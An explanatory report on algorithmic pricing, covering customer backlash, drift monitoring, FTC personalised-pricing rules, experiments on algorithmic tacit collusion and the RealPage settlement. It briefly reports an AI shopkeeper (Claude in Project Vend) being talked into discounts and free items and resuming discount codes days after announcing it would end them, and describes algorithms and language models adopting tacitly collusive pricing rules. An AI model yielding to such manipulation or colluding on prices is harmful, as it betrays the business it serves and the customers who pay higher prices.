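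## Using customer reactions to correct the algorithm

Some customers pay a high price once and never come back, and their purchase looks like any other in the sales data. Even a perfect estimate of how many units sell at each price doesn't account for these lost customers, so software that maximises this week's profit can keep making price changes that lose money over the year.

### Profit now and customers later

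A firm can correct for this by subtracting an estimate of the damage from the software's objective:

corrected profit = current profit − expected future profit lost

If demand is 140 − 2p, where p is the price, and each unit costs 10, raising the price from 30 to 40 increases current profit from 1,600 to 1,800. But if each of the 60 people who buy at 40 brings in 4 less in future profit as a result, the firm loses 240 later and ends up 40 worse off. The increase is profitable overall only if the average loss per buyer is below 3.33. This leaves out the 20 people who would have bought at 30 but not at 40, some of whom may not return.

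A very small change in loyalty can cost 4 per buyer. Suppose each purchase earns the firm 20, and after each one there is an 80% chance that the customer comes back for another. The expected future profit from that customer is

20 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 80

If the chance falls to 79%, the figure drops to about 75.

The corrected objective can also give a price between the two. Suppose the loss per buyer grows by 0.40 for every 1 that the firm adds to the old price of 30. The best price is then 33.33, which earns 1,711 now and costs 98 later, leaving the firm 13 better off than at 30. If the loss grows by 0.50 instead, the firm should not raise its price.

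The result also depends on how long the higher price lasts. If customers resent the increase once and then get used to it, the firm gains 200 every week and recovers the 240 in a little over a week. If demand drops back after one week, the gain stops but the customers who left don't return. The correction therefore matters most for brief increases, such as Uber's surge fares during the London Bridge attack.

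Large short-run gains can tempt a firm to ignore future losses. Chicago Booth's *Is a Fair Price the Same Price for All?* describes a randomised field experiment at a large digital firm, in which researchers estimated that personalised prices would raise expected profit by 19% compared with the best single price. For example, a firm making a profit of 1,800 from 60 buyers would gain 342, but a future loss of 5.70 per buyer would cancel that gain.

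*Your AI is already setting prices* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026) describes an unnamed fashion platform where AI pricing raised margins by 8% in 21 days, but sales were down 40% three months later. There was no comparison group, as there would be in an experiment, so a change of season or a new competitor could have caused some or all of the fall.

### Experiments on antagonism and fairness

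*Price Stickiness and Customer Antagonism* (Anderson and Simester, 2010) tested whether customers punish a retailer when they see it selling a product for less than they paid earlier. The randomised field experiment lasted 28 months and involved more than 50,000 customers. Those who saw the lower price bought less afterwards, and the effect was largest among the retailer's most valuable customers, who had bought most recently and at the highest prices. Average revenue from these customers fell by over $90.

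The effect spread to the retailer's other products, and many customers stopped buying from it altogether. Anderson and Simester estimated the total lost profit at about $155,000 and found the same pattern at a second firm in a different product category. The loss averages only about $3 per person across 50,000 people, so a firm that looked at the average customer could easily miss it.

Price cuts did the damage in this experiment, so a corrected objective has to cover them too. Suppose the firm charged 40 last week and sold 60 units, and demand has now fallen back to 100 − 2p. Cutting the price to 30 raises this week's profit by 200, from 600 to 800. If all 60 of last week's buyers see the new price and each becomes worth 4 less to the firm, the cut costs 240 and the firm would do better to wait. If only half of them see it, the cut costs 120 and is still worth making. After a brief spike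 in demand, the firm can thus lose customers both when it raises the price and when it lowers it again, which is a reason to limit price changes in both directions.

In Texas McCombs' *Dynamic Pricing Can Optimize Profits but Alienate Customers*, the marketing scholar Gizem Yalcin Williams says that people feel smart when they see the price go up after they have bought. A retailer launching a product may therefore annoy fewer early buyers by starting low and raising the price than by starting high and cutting it.

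Customers also care who sets the price. Duani, Barasch and Morwitz (2024), in *Demographic Pricing in the Digital Age*, found that people considered prices based on characteristics such as age and gender fairer when an algorithm set them than when a person did. They felt less judged and thought the decision was less exploitative and better justified. Barasch said in *Consumers are more tolerant when algorithms drive price discrimination* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2024) that people see the algorithm's decision as "just math, not personal". The difference in perceived fairness was smaller for a more common and less controversial kind of price discrimination.

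This finding is a problem for firms that advertise human oversight, because customers may resent an age-based price more if they know a manager approved it than if software had set it alone. However, the study measured opinions about fairness, and people who call a price fair may still shop elsewhere. A 2020 study by Priester and colleagues found that people consider prices tailored to individuals less fair than prices set for broader groups. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, cites that study in its *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026).

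### From a signal to a correction

A firm needs several kinds of evidence about customers' reactions, because the fastest signals are the least reliable.

| Signal | Typical delay | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Hours or days | Prices that customers notice and dislike | Many unhappy customers say nothing |
| Refund requests | Days or weeks | Regret after buying | Numbers depend on how easy refunds are |
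| Surveys | Weeks | Views of customers who don't complain | People may not act as they answer |
| Repeat purchases | Months | Future profit lost | Service, quality and rivals affect them too |
| Price-gap audits | Hours or days | Differences that no single customer can see | They don't show whether customers mind |

In a price-gap audit, staff look up the same product at the same moment from different accounts, devices or places and compare the prices.

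For each signal, the firm sets a threshold in advance, because choosing it afterwards makes it too easy to explain away a bad week. The firm also names the person who investigates when the signal crosses the threshold.

The investigator then looks for the cause, first by comparing actual sales with the forecast. If sales match the forecast but fewer buyers return, the demand model is probably sound and the objective leaves out something that matters. If sales miss the forecast, the more likely cause is a faulty input or a wrong estimate of demand, perhaps one that managers' overrides have distorted. Sometimes sales and repeat purchases both look normal, but customers object to one kind of price, such as a higher charge for cold drinks on hot days.

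Depending on the diagnosis, the firm can add the loss per buyer to the objective, repair or remove an input, or set a price limit. A limit can work nearly as well as a better objective. In the example where the loss per buyer grows by 0.40 for each 1 added to the price, correcting the objective leads to a price of 33.33 and a gain of 13. A price ceiling of 35 leads to a gain of 10, and the firm doesn't need to know the 0.40 precisely to set it.

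Finally, the firm checks whether the correction worked, ideally by applying it to a random part of the business and comparing repeat purchases there with those in the rest. The firm needs about 25,500 customers in each group, roughly the scale of Anderson and Simester's experiment, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the return rate from 80% to 79% at the usual 5% significance level. If it waits until customers have had five chances to return, the share still buying differs by two percentage points instead of one, and about 8,500 customers per group are enough.

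A shop with 60 buyers a week can't run such a test. It has to rely on surveys, conversations with customers, and price limits cautious enough that it doesn't need a precise estimate.

### Telling drift from noise

Drift is a growing gap between the pricing software's objective and the company's goals, or between the assumptions built into the software and how the market behaves. Drift can change the number of complaints and refunds, but these also rise and fall by chance, so a firm has to distinguish drift from random variation.

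Suppose a shop normally gets 1,000 orders and ten complaints about prices a week. If customers complain independently of each other, chance alone will produce 15 or more complaints in about four weeks a year. Investigating each of those weeks would waste time. Chance will produce 20 or more only about once every five or six years, so 20 is a reasonable threshold for detecting a sudden problem.

A threshold of 20 complaints in a week is poor at catching gradual drift in the pricing software. If drift raises the shop's average from 10 complaints a week to 13, the shop would wait about 23 weeks, on average, for a week with 20 or more. The total over a longer period is more useful. Over 12 weeks, the shop would normally expect 120 complaints, with a standard deviation of about 11. After the drift, it would get around 156, a total that chance alone would produce in only about one in a thousand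 such periods. The shop can use the weekly threshold to catch sudden jumps and the 12-week total to catch gradual change.

These calculations don't hold when complaints are connected. One widely shared post can prompt 50 messages about the same price, but together they are only one piece of evidence about how customers feel. False alarms also increase with the number of product groups a firm monitors. If it monitors 100 separate groups with the same number of complaints each, the threshold of 20 will produce a false alarm about every three weeks.

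A comparison group helps rule out other causes. If complaints rise just as fast for products whose prices haven't changed, the cause may be something else, such as late deliveries. Without a comparison group, the firm can at least compare each month with the same month a year earlier.

Monitoring only the latest price changes can miss gradual drift. Candelon and colleagues describe a pricing agent that learned that certain clients accept a 15% premium and six months later is still applying and extending it, although no single decision is big enough to prompt a review. A price that rises by 1% a week goes up by 68% in a year without reaching a 10% weekly cap. A firm should therefore also compare today's prices with those of six or twelve months ago.

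### Who complains, and who just leaves

Complaints would be a biased sample even if a firm recorded all of them. In a 2004 paper that the FTC cites, Xia and colleagues explain that buyers who feel unfairly treated may complain, ask for a refund, warn others or leave, choosing whichever is most likely to put things right with the least trouble. A shopper with a rival's app on the same phone can leave with less effort than it takes to write a complaint.

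Complaints can mislead a firm about which customers are upset. Suppose a shop has 100 regular customers and 900 occasional ones, and a price rise upsets 40 of the regulars and 90 of the others. One in ten of the upset regulars complains and the rest go elsewhere, while three in ten of the upset occasional customers complain. The shop gets 31 complaints, 27 of them from occasional customers. It might conclude that its regulars don't mind, even though they were four times as likely as occasional customers to be upset. This is a realistic worry because Anderson and Simester found that the customers who reacted most strongly were the most valuable ones.

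Customers also can't complain about price differences they don't know about, such as when one person pays more than a neighbour for the same milk. And if people resent an algorithm's prices less than a manager's, a firm that automates its pricing may get fewer complaints without treating customers any better.

The remedy is to survey a random sample of customers, including some who have stopped buying, and to weight the answers by how much each kind of customer is worth to the firm. Former customers are the hardest to reach, so the firm should check whether those who reply resemble those who don't.

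Some people complain because it gets them a lower price. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office, as described in *Project Vend*. Customers talked Claude into giving them many discount codes and some free items. When one employee questioned offering a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff, Claude announced a plan to end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

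Such a shopkeeper responds to the customer at hand and neglects the business, which is the opposite mistake from that of software that maximises weekly profit. Suppose the firm in the earlier example charges 40 and gives 10 off to anyone who asks. If six of its 60 buyers ask, this costs 60. If they all ask, profit falls from 1,800 to 1,200, though a satisfaction survey of those buyers would probably show excellent results. Charging everyone 30 would earn 1,600, because the lower listed price would also attract the 20 customers put off by 40.

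Anthropic's customers enjoyed testing the system, so ordinary shoppers might push it less hard. In its December 2025 report on the project's second phase, Anthropic said one of the more effective changes was making the AI check a product's cost and delivery time before quoting a price. A firm can similarly let customer service staff or a chatbot settle individual complaints within a fixed budget, while someone else decides whether the complaints justify changing the pricing software.

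### Wendy's, Instacart and Walmart

Public reaction sometimes forces a firm to announce a limit on its pricing when it had not planned to. In February 2024 Kirk Tanner, chief executive of the hamburger chain Wendy's, told investors that the company would begin testing dynamic pricing as early as 2025. Many people took this to mean that a burger would cost more at lunchtime. Later that month the company said it had never planned to raise prices at busy times and would not do so. It said its new digital menu boards could help it offer discounts at quieter times.

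Wendy's says it responded to the reaction by correcting a misunderstanding, not by reversing a policy. Even so, it made a public commitment that restricts its software. The commitment is easier to keep than it sounds, because a chain that charges 40 normally and 30 in the afternoon has the same prices as one that charges 30 normally and 40 at lunch. Customers may still react very differently to a discount than to a surcharge.

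The grocery delivery company Instacart ended a pricing practice after advocacy groups and a consumer organisation carried out what amounted to an outside audit of its price gaps. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) explains that the researchers had 437 volunteers in four cities add the same items from the same shop to their Instacart baskets at the same time, without buying them. About 74% of the items had more than one price. In a presentation of the study, Gardner and Gedye (2026) describe five controlled experiments in September 2025, in which volunteers took screenshots so that the researchers could compare prices.

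On 22 December 2025, Instacart announced it was ending all such price tests immediately. Retailers could no longer use its Eversight software to run them, and two families shopping for the same items from the same store at the same time would see the same prices. The company said the tests had never used personal data or responded to supply and demand, but conceded the tests had left some people questioning its prices.

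Customers were only one source of pressure on Instacart. Consumer Reports, one of the organisations behind the study, noted that the announcement followed a proposed federal law against some kinds of individualised pricing and a reported FTC investigation. The case therefore can't show how many customers Instacart would have lost if it had continued.

The Instacart case also shows that using price tests to correct an algorithm can conflict with responding to customers' reactions. Random price tests are one of the best ways to keep a demand model accurate, and Instacart describes its tests as roughly that. Customers objected because the tests charged people different prices for the same item. A retailer can avoid this by randomising across stores or weeks, so that everyone in a shop at a given time pays the same. Instacart still lets retailers vary prices from store to store. But a test in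 20 stores gives much less precise results than one with thousands of shoppers, because local events can affect a whole store at once. Varying prices from week to week brings back the problem that Anderson and Simester found, because some people will see a lower price soon after paying a higher one.

On 25 September 2026, Walmart's chief executive, John Furner, wrote in a letter that the retailer did not set prices by who the customer is or by the time of day, and would not in future. At that point, no one had shown that Walmart priced by identity. According to Fortune's *Walmart CEO says that the retail giant and its AI shopping assistant* (2026), the letter responded to worries about the digital price labels that Walmart was installing. Furner also promised that Sparky, the company's AI shopping assistant, would not raise a customer's price or hide cheaper products that would meet the customer's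 needs.

The letter mostly describes what Walmart said it was already doing. In March, the company's *How the Shelf Got Smarter and Our Jobs Got Easier* (2026) explained that employees review and send out approved price changes, usually outside shopping hours, and that everyone in a store pays the same price for an item. A store carries more than 120,000 items and has thousands of price updates a week, so employees must review each change quickly or review many at once.

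The pledge restricts the pricing software's inputs as well as its prices. According to Walmart's *Low prices. Quality goods. Always*, the software may use costs, competition, stock, geography and season, but not a customer's browsing history, location or apparent urgency. The same page rules out a "higher individualized Walmart-controlled price". That wording doesn't cover prices that other sellers set on Walmart's website, and it doesn't rule out personal discounts. If a shop lists a product at 40 and gives selected customers 10 off, everyone else pays 10 more, just as if the shop had listed it at 30 and charged them a surcharge.

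The pledge costs a shop profit when demand rises. If a heatwave raises demand for fans from 100 − 2p to 140 − 2p, a shop that keeps its price at 30 instead of raising it to 40 gives up 200 in profit. Walmart argues in *Pricing* that surge and surveillance pricing undermine customers' trust, but it has published no estimate of what that trust is worth. In this example, keeping the price at 30 is more profitable overall if the rise would have reduced future profit by more than 3.33 per buyer. Any two shoppers can easily check part of the pledge by comparing the prices on their phones.

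### What the FTC has proposed

Most shoppers will never make that comparison, and the FTC wants firms to tell them when a price is personalised. It defines personalised pricing as using personal data to set prices based on what a company believes an individual is willing to spend. According to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026), FTC commissioners voted 2–0 in August 2026 to seek public comment on a policy statement, and the agency later extended the deadline to 25 September.

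The FTC acknowledges that it has no authority to ban personalised pricing in all circumstances. Its argument rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. People who see a price on a shelf or product page reasonably expect others to see the same one. A firm that personalises the price without telling them is therefore probably breaking the law, because they can't avoid a higher price they don't know about. The argument is weaker for insurance and loans, where people expect the price to depend on their risk.

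Under the proposal, a firm would have to disclose clearly that the price is personalized, how it set the price and what types of data it used. Telling customers that the price was "specially selected" would probably be misleading. The firm could probably comply by explaining that it based the price on an estimate of the customer's willingness to pay, using earlier purchases through the same account, as long as this is accurate and complete.

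The FTC's examples of undisclosed pricing that would raise concerns include a grocery chain that charges more for milk because its data show several children in the household, and a hotel that charges more because it believes the guest is travelling to a funeral. Software could arrive at both prices without anyone intending it, by finding that such customers are less sensitive to price. To prevent this, a firm has to check which inputs its software uses, as well as how high its prices go.

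Disclosure would also improve the feedback a firm receives. A customer who knows that a price reflects an estimate of household income can tell the firm if the estimate is wrong, and the firm can correct it. The FTC compares this to American credit law, which requires a company to notify people it charges more because of a credit report and lets them dispute errors in the report. But disclosure may also drive customers away, which gives the firm a reason to stop personalising prices altogether.

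The statement would not be binding, and the FTC would still have to prove in each case it brought that the firm had broken an existing law. It leaves open whether some personalised prices are unfair even with full disclosure. Its definition depends on personal data, so purely random tests like those Instacart described seem to fall outside its main rule, although they also conflict with the expectation that everyone sees the same price.

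State regulators and lawmakers across the country also treat personalised pricing as a priority, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes enforcement in New Jersey, Maryland, Connecticut and New York as aggressive. If the states' requirements differ, a national retailer may find it simpler to keep personal data out of its pricing software everywhere than to maintain separate inputs and disclosures for each state.

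## Overrides and limits among competing firms

Customers who dislike a price can usually go to a rival, but this protects them less if the rival's software keeps its prices high too. This can happen without any agreement between the firms, which economists call tacit collusion. In the earlier price-matching example, two firms have no costs and each faces demand of 90 − 2p + p′, where p′ is the rival's price. Each earns 1,800 a day at the competitive price of 30 and 2,025 at 45, but the high price would not normally last, because either firm could earn 2,278 by cutting to 33.75. It can last if each firm's software checks the other's price daily and responds to a cut by charging 30 for the next two days. A firm that cuts to 33.75 then gains 253 on the first day but loses at least 225 on each of the next two, so both firms do better by staying at 45. A programmer can write such a rule, and self-learning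 algorithms have learned similar ones in simulations by Calvano and colleagues (2020) and Klein (2021).

A manager who is allowed to override the software could break this pattern by cutting the price anyway. Two laboratory experiments suggest that the effect of human control depends on when people can step in and what the software's supplier shows them.

### Overriding an algorithm that colludes

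In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) asked 300 participants in Düsseldorf and Potsdam to act as competing firms. Each market had two sellers of the same product and 60 computerised buyers, who bought from the cheaper seller and would pay up to 4. Sellers had no costs and chose whole-number prices from 0 to 5. If both charged 4, they split the buyers and earned 120 each per round. If one cut its price to 3 while the other stayed at 4, it earned 180 and the other earned nothing. The researchers treated prices of 2 or less as competitive.

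Some participants could use an algorithm that had learned in simulations to collude with copies of itself. It starts at a price of 4 and stays there as long as both sellers charge 4. If either seller deviates, it charges 1 until both have charged 1 in the same round, then returns to 4. A seller who undercuts it once therefore earns 180 and then 30, or 210 over two rounds, compared with 240 for staying at 4.

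One group of 100 participants set every price by hand. Another 100 could delegate all their pricing to the algorithm for a whole game, and the remaining 100 could get recommendations from it and override any of them. Everyone played five games, with new pairings for each, and each game had a 95% chance of continuing after every round. All participants had practised against the algorithm.

| | Prices set by hand | Full delegation available | Recommendations available |
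|---|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions to use the algorithm | | 53% | 82% |
| Average market price, first game | 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Average market price, last game | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

People were more willing to use an algorithm they could overrule, as in the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. But by the last game, market prices (the lower of the two sellers' prices) were lower in both groups with access to the algorithm than in the group without it, where people had gradually learned to cooperate.

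The recommendations raised prices at first. In the opening round of the first game, the market price averaged 3.3 with recommendations and 2.4 without the algorithm. When the algorithm recommended 4, participants followed it in 50% to 79% of cases, depending on the game, and those who deviated charged 2.2 less on average. After a deviation the algorithm recommended 1, and in 32% to 43% of those cases participants charged more. Some may have been trying to restore the high price, but the algorithm would not recommend 4 again until both sellers had charged 1, so these overrides prolonged the low recommendations, for up to 21 rounds. Prices averaged about 2.5 in markets where both sellers had chosen to receive recommendations, whereas the price was always 4 where both had delegated fully.

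Full delegation failed for a different reason. In about half of the full-delegation markets, only one seller handed over pricing. In 44 of 127 such markets, the other seller undercut the algorithm, charged 1 to end the punishment, then undercut it again. Repeating this earns an average of 105 a round, less than the 120 from cooperation, but leaves the algorithm's user with only 15. Users who faced this tactic actually earned 21.1 a round, compared with 90.4 for those who didn't, and fewer people delegated in later games. Normann and colleagues conclude that some participants were willing to give up profit to beat their opponent. Managers whose pay depends on profit might be less willing, so the experiment may overstate how well rivalry protects customers.

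### Writing the rules in advance

Small online sellers often use repricers, programs that adjust prices by simple rules the seller has chosen. For *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) built a dashboard modelled on these products and tested it with 966 people, recruited online and matched in pairs. Each participant chose a starting price, a response to winning the last sale and a response to losing it. The rules then ran for 50 periods, and participants could not intervene during the game. Each pair played five games, and participants could revise their rules between games.

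One buyer bought one unit per period from the cheaper seller, at a price between 2 and 10. The competitive price was 2, and the sellers' combined profit would have been highest at 10. The researchers varied only the advice and shortcuts on the dashboard, and every participant could still choose any rule.

| What participants had besides the basic dashboard | Average market price |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.43 |
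| A neutral language-model adviser | 3.52 |
| A warning against price wars | 4.13 |
| The warning, and an adviser told to promote higher profits | 4.15 |
| The warning, and a menu of three ready-made rules | 4.26 |
| The warning, and one recommended rule available in one click | 5.28 |

The one-click rule started at 10 and then matched the rival's last price. Rules of this general type made up 8% of those participants wrote on the basic dashboard and 40% with the one-click option. Every treatment except the neutral adviser raised prices by a statistically significant amount. Most of the increase came from higher starting prices, and the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant after accounting for those prices.

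The researchers then tested whether both sellers had to see the same shortcut for prices to rise, by running rules from the first game against rules written on the basic dashboard. Rules from the one-click group still raised the market price by 0.63, about a third of the 1.85 increase when both sellers had the option. A software supplier may therefore be able to raise prices even when its customers' rivals use other software, although the effect is larger when they share a supplier.

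The language-model adviser was Llama 3.3, released by Meta in December 2024. About two thirds of the participants who had both the warning and the adviser consulted it, but adding the adviser did not raise prices above those with the warning alone. In a separate test, the researchers had language models write the rules themselves. Llama's rules led to lower prices than people's rules did on the basic dashboard. The highest average price in any group, human or machine, came from GLM-5, a Chinese model released in February 2026, when it used its reasoning mode, working through the problem before answering. When the researchers mixed different models and settings, prices averaged 3.55, close to the human figure of 3.43, but in the 15 pairs where both models used reasoning, the average was 5.20. The only adviser tested was a weak model, so the experiment does not show how a stronger one would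 affect the prices people choose.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The main difference between the experiments is when people made their decisions. In the first, participants with recommendations could react to the other seller in every round, and their overrides disrupted both the punishment and the return to high prices. In the second, participants' rules were fixed for 50 periods, so a seller who cut its price could expect a matching rule to cut its price too. Matching rules could also return to high prices more easily because they just follow the other seller, while the colluding algorithm raised its price only after both sellers had charged 1 in the same round. Participants in the second experiment also kept the same opponent for all five games, which makes cooperation easier.

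The experiments also measured prices against different benchmarks. Nobody in the second one set prices by hand, so it shows how much a supplier's advice and shortcuts add to prices, but not whether the dashboard itself makes prices higher than manual pricing would. Even with the one-click rule, prices were only about 41% of the way from the competitive price to the most profitable one. Participants in both experiments were not pricing managers, and each market had two sellers. Tacit collusion generally becomes harder with more sellers.

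Economic theory mostly leaves out managers' overrides. Normann and colleagues name a 2024 model by Matthew Leisten as one of the few exceptions, and group it with research on commitment, which means binding a firm to a pricing rule even when breaking the rule would earn it more. Suppose that, of the two firms from the start of this section, the first uses software that always matches the second's price on the same day. The second firm then sets the price for both, and it earns the most by charging 45. But the first firm's manager can then override the software, charge 33.75 and earn 2,278 instead of 2,025. The second firm's revenue falls to 1,519, below the 1,800 it would earn if both charged 30. If it expects the override, it has good reason not to charge 45.

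The commitment holds if overriding is slow or troublesome. A manager who values the effort at more than 253 will leave the price at 45. The effort an override takes can therefore affect competition as much as the right to make one.

Limits can also affect how rivals behave. Suppose two firms both charge 45, and one follows the rule of thumb for petrol stations, charging its rival's price whenever that is below the algorithm's. If the rival cuts its price to 33.75 and the firm matches it immediately, the rival earns 1,898 instead of 2,025. The rival therefore has no reason to cut its price, so a limit that keeps one firm from overpricing can also keep prices high across the market.

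### How RealPage's software treated overrides and rent cuts

The best-known legal dispute over these controls concerns RealPage, the largest American supplier of rent-setting software for ordinary apartment buildings. The US Department of Justice and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025. According to the Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the government alleged that landlords had unlawfully agreed to share confidential data through the software and to align their pricing by using it. RealPage denies wrongdoing, and the government settled with it before the allegations were tested at trial.

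Landlords could reject the rents that RealPage recommended, but according to the American Antitrust Institute (2026), an advocacy group that summarised the government's complaint, RealPage made this difficult and time-consuming and encouraged them to use auto-accept instead. Auto-accept applied only to rents that met certain conditions, such as a maximum increase or decrease. RealPage also employed pricing advisors, who helped landlords configure the software and manage their rents. A landlord's manager who was unsure about a recommendation might therefore discuss it with a RealPage employee.

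Several of the software's limits were allegedly one-sided. The government said the software used competitors' data to calculate a floor and a ceiling for each type of apartment. It would not recommend a rent below the floor, but it could recommend one above the ceiling. If the range was $1,800 to $2,200, for example, it might recommend $2,300 but never $1,750.

Another limit, called the governor, restricted changes in the recommended rent. Hillenbrand and colleagues describe the allegation that the software applied the revenue-maximising rent immediately when that rent rose, but used a lagged average when it fell. Suppose the revenue-maximising rent has long been $2,000, drops to $1,800 for three weeks and then returns to $2,000. The table compares a governor whose average covers the current week and the previous three with a limit of 2.5% a week on both increases and decreases.

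| Week | Best rent | One-sided governor | Symmetric 2.5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,800 | $1,950 | $1,950 |
| 2 | $1,800 | $1,900 | $1,901 |
| 3 | $1,800 | $1,850 | $1,854 |
| 4 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $1,900 |
| 5 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $1,948 |
| 6 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $1,996 |
| 7 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Average | $1,914 | $1,957 | $1,936 |

Both limits slow the fall in rents, but only the symmetric one also slows the recovery. Under the governor, which limits only cuts, tenants who sign a lease in the first three weeks pay more, and those who sign later do not pay less to make up for it. A firm might limit price cuts because its demand model could be wrong, but that is also a reason to limit increases.

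The software could also raise rents by lowering the target number of apartments to let. If demand at rent p is 100 − 2p, a landlord can fill 40 apartments at a rent of 30. If the software lowers the target to 36, the rent rises to 32. Another rule, the sold-out guardrail, raised the recommended rent once a type of apartment had reached its target occupancy.

### What the settlement requires

The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), filed that November, covers each of these features and gives RealPage 180 days to change most of them.

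| Feature | Requirement in the proposed judgment |
|---|---|
| Auto-accept | Each user must set the conditions, including the largest increase or decrease |
| Governor | The limit must be the same in both directions, at a percentage the user chooses |
| Floor and ceiling | Users must be able to let recommendations fall below the floor by as much as they exceed the ceiling |
| Letting target | The software may not reduce it, except to round to a whole number of leases |
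| Sold-out guardrail | It may use only the property's own information |
| Overrides | RealPage may not prohibit, discourage or impede them |
| Acceptance | RealPage may not require landlords to accept recommendations or reward them for it |

The judgment bars RealPage from rewarding its staff for getting landlords to accept its recommendations. Pricing advisors may still discuss rents and settings with individual landlords, but they may use only public data or that landlord's own data. Landlords may record their reasons for overrides in the software, creating a log that can help a firm improve its demand model.

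The restrictions on data are at least as important. The software generally may not use confidential data from other owners' buildings to recommend a rent. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. An outside monitor checks compliance for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months. The judgment lasts seven years, but the government can end it after four.

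The Department of Justice expects user-set limits to promote independent decisions, but they may do less than it hopes if most landlords choose whatever the supplier suggests. In the dashboard experiment, participants could write any rule, yet a one-click suggestion still raised prices by more than half. Hillenbrand and colleagues therefore argue that requiring symmetry may be too narrow a standard, since none of the features they tested pushed prices in one direction only.

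The court approved the settlement in May 2026. The summary of MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) called the approval preliminary, despite the title. But *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported that the judge had signed off on the deal, local broadcaster WSOC-TV described a final judgment of nearly 40 pages, and a later Department of Justice document refers to the judgment as entered.

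In RealPage's statement on the settlement, its lawyer Stephen Weissman welcomed the Justice Department's "willingness to bless the legality" of the company's product changes. That goes further than the proposed judgment, which settles the case without the court deciding any issue of fact or law. In September 2026, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*, a group of states with their own case against RealPage asked the court to reject the company's argument that the federal settlement had made that case moot.

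Renters brought their own lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators in 2022 and 2023. Strupp (2026) reported in November, in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, that a federal court in Tennessee had approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in that litigation. Because these defendants also settled, the case produced no verdict on whether landlords who could override the software had still fixed prices.

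### Objections to the settlement

The American Antitrust Institute sent the government its criticisms in February 2026, before the court approved the deal, including one about data that landlords enter themselves. A landlord who learns a competitor's plans could enter them into the software, which could then use them to recommend rents to that landlord. The proposed judgment does not prevent this, because its definition of other owners' data excludes anything a user has entered. The government's explanation that recommendations will use only public data and the owner's own confidential data therefore does not match the text. But the institute overstates the problem when it says that RealPage may also train its models on data entered by landlords, because the proposed judgment forbids that.

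The institute also found the definition of an "unaffiliated" property ambiguous. On one reading, RealPage could keep using confidential data from all its customers to recommend rents to each of them, which would defeat the purpose of the settlement. The institute thinks other parts of the text favour the stricter reading, as does the government's explanation. It raised the point because a company under a court order has an incentive to choose the reading that suits it best.

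The institute's broadest objection is that RealPage can still give competing landlords recommendations based on the same pricing rules. Better protection for overrides does not remove this risk if the recommendations influence even landlords who reject them. The institute asked the government to track rents in the affected cities and reopen the case if rents stay above competitive levels. The proposed judgment gives the government five years to seek further remedies from the court.

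### Hotels that could ignore the software

Courts gave more weight to hotels' freedom to reject recommended rates in two cases about hotel pricing software. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, hotel guests alleged that hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had kept room rates high by using the same supplier's pricing software. A federal judge in Nevada dismissed the case in May 2024 because the guests had not plausibly alleged that the hotels had to accept the recommended rates or that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data.

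A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2025, but it considered a narrower question. By then the guests had dropped their claim that the hotels had conspired with one another, and argued only that each hotel's contract with the supplier unlawfully restrained trade. The court rejected this argument, partly because the contracts left each hotel free to set its own rates. It did not hold that a right to override protects competitors who have agreed to use the same prices.

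In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars*, guests of Atlantic City casino hotels alleged that the hotels accepted about 90% of the software's recommendations. A federal judge in New Jersey dismissed the case in September 2024, noting that the hotels could still set their own rates and that the guests had not alleged any pooling of confidential data. The guests appealed, and the American Antitrust Institute supported the appeals in both cases.

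The Department of Justice and the FTC had also intervened in the Atlantic City case, arguing that competitors can break the law by jointly delegating part of their pricing to one supplier, even if each remains free to depart from the supplier's recommendations. A 1960 federal appeals court decision supports this principle. It held that car dealers in California had fixed prices by agreeing on a common list price, although they bargained with customers and often sold for less.

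An agreement was hard to prove in the hotel cases because the hotels had signed separate contracts with a software company at different times, whereas the car dealers had agreed on a price list through their trade association. The renters suing RealPage had stronger evidence. When the Tennessee court let their main claims proceed in December 2023, it stressed that each landlord had supplied confidential data knowing that RealPage required the same from competitors and would use all of it to recommend rents. A hotel has reason to buy useful software whatever its rivals do, but handing over confidential data makes more sense if rivals do the same.

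### Does a right to override show independent pricing?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. It does not prohibit a firm from charging a high price on its own, even if it expects its rivals to do the same. A firm that can reject any recommendation can therefore argue that each price is its own decision, and the argument is stronger if its managers often do so. Cartels also have to stop their members from undercutting the agreed price, and software that lets any member cut its price at will does little to prevent this. The colluding algorithm in the first experiment held the price at 4 whenever both sellers had delegated fully, but not when they could override it.

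A recommendation can change the price even when the manager rejects it. The American Antitrust Institute gives the example of software that recommends a 20% rent increase to every landlord in a market. Each landlord expects the others to have received similar advice, and so feels safe raising rents by 10%.

Suppose that, in the two-firm example, both firms charge 30, the software recommends 36, and both managers compromise on 33. They have rejected every recommendation, so the acceptance rate is zero, but prices have risen by 10% and each firm earns 1,881 instead of 1,800. A manager who then looked for the best response to the rival's price of 33 would cut to 30.75 and earn 1,891. Repeated cuts like this would eventually bring both prices back to 30. But the first cut raises earnings by only 10, and a busy manager may never make it, just as the hotel managers in the earlier study left small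 gains unclaimed for weeks.

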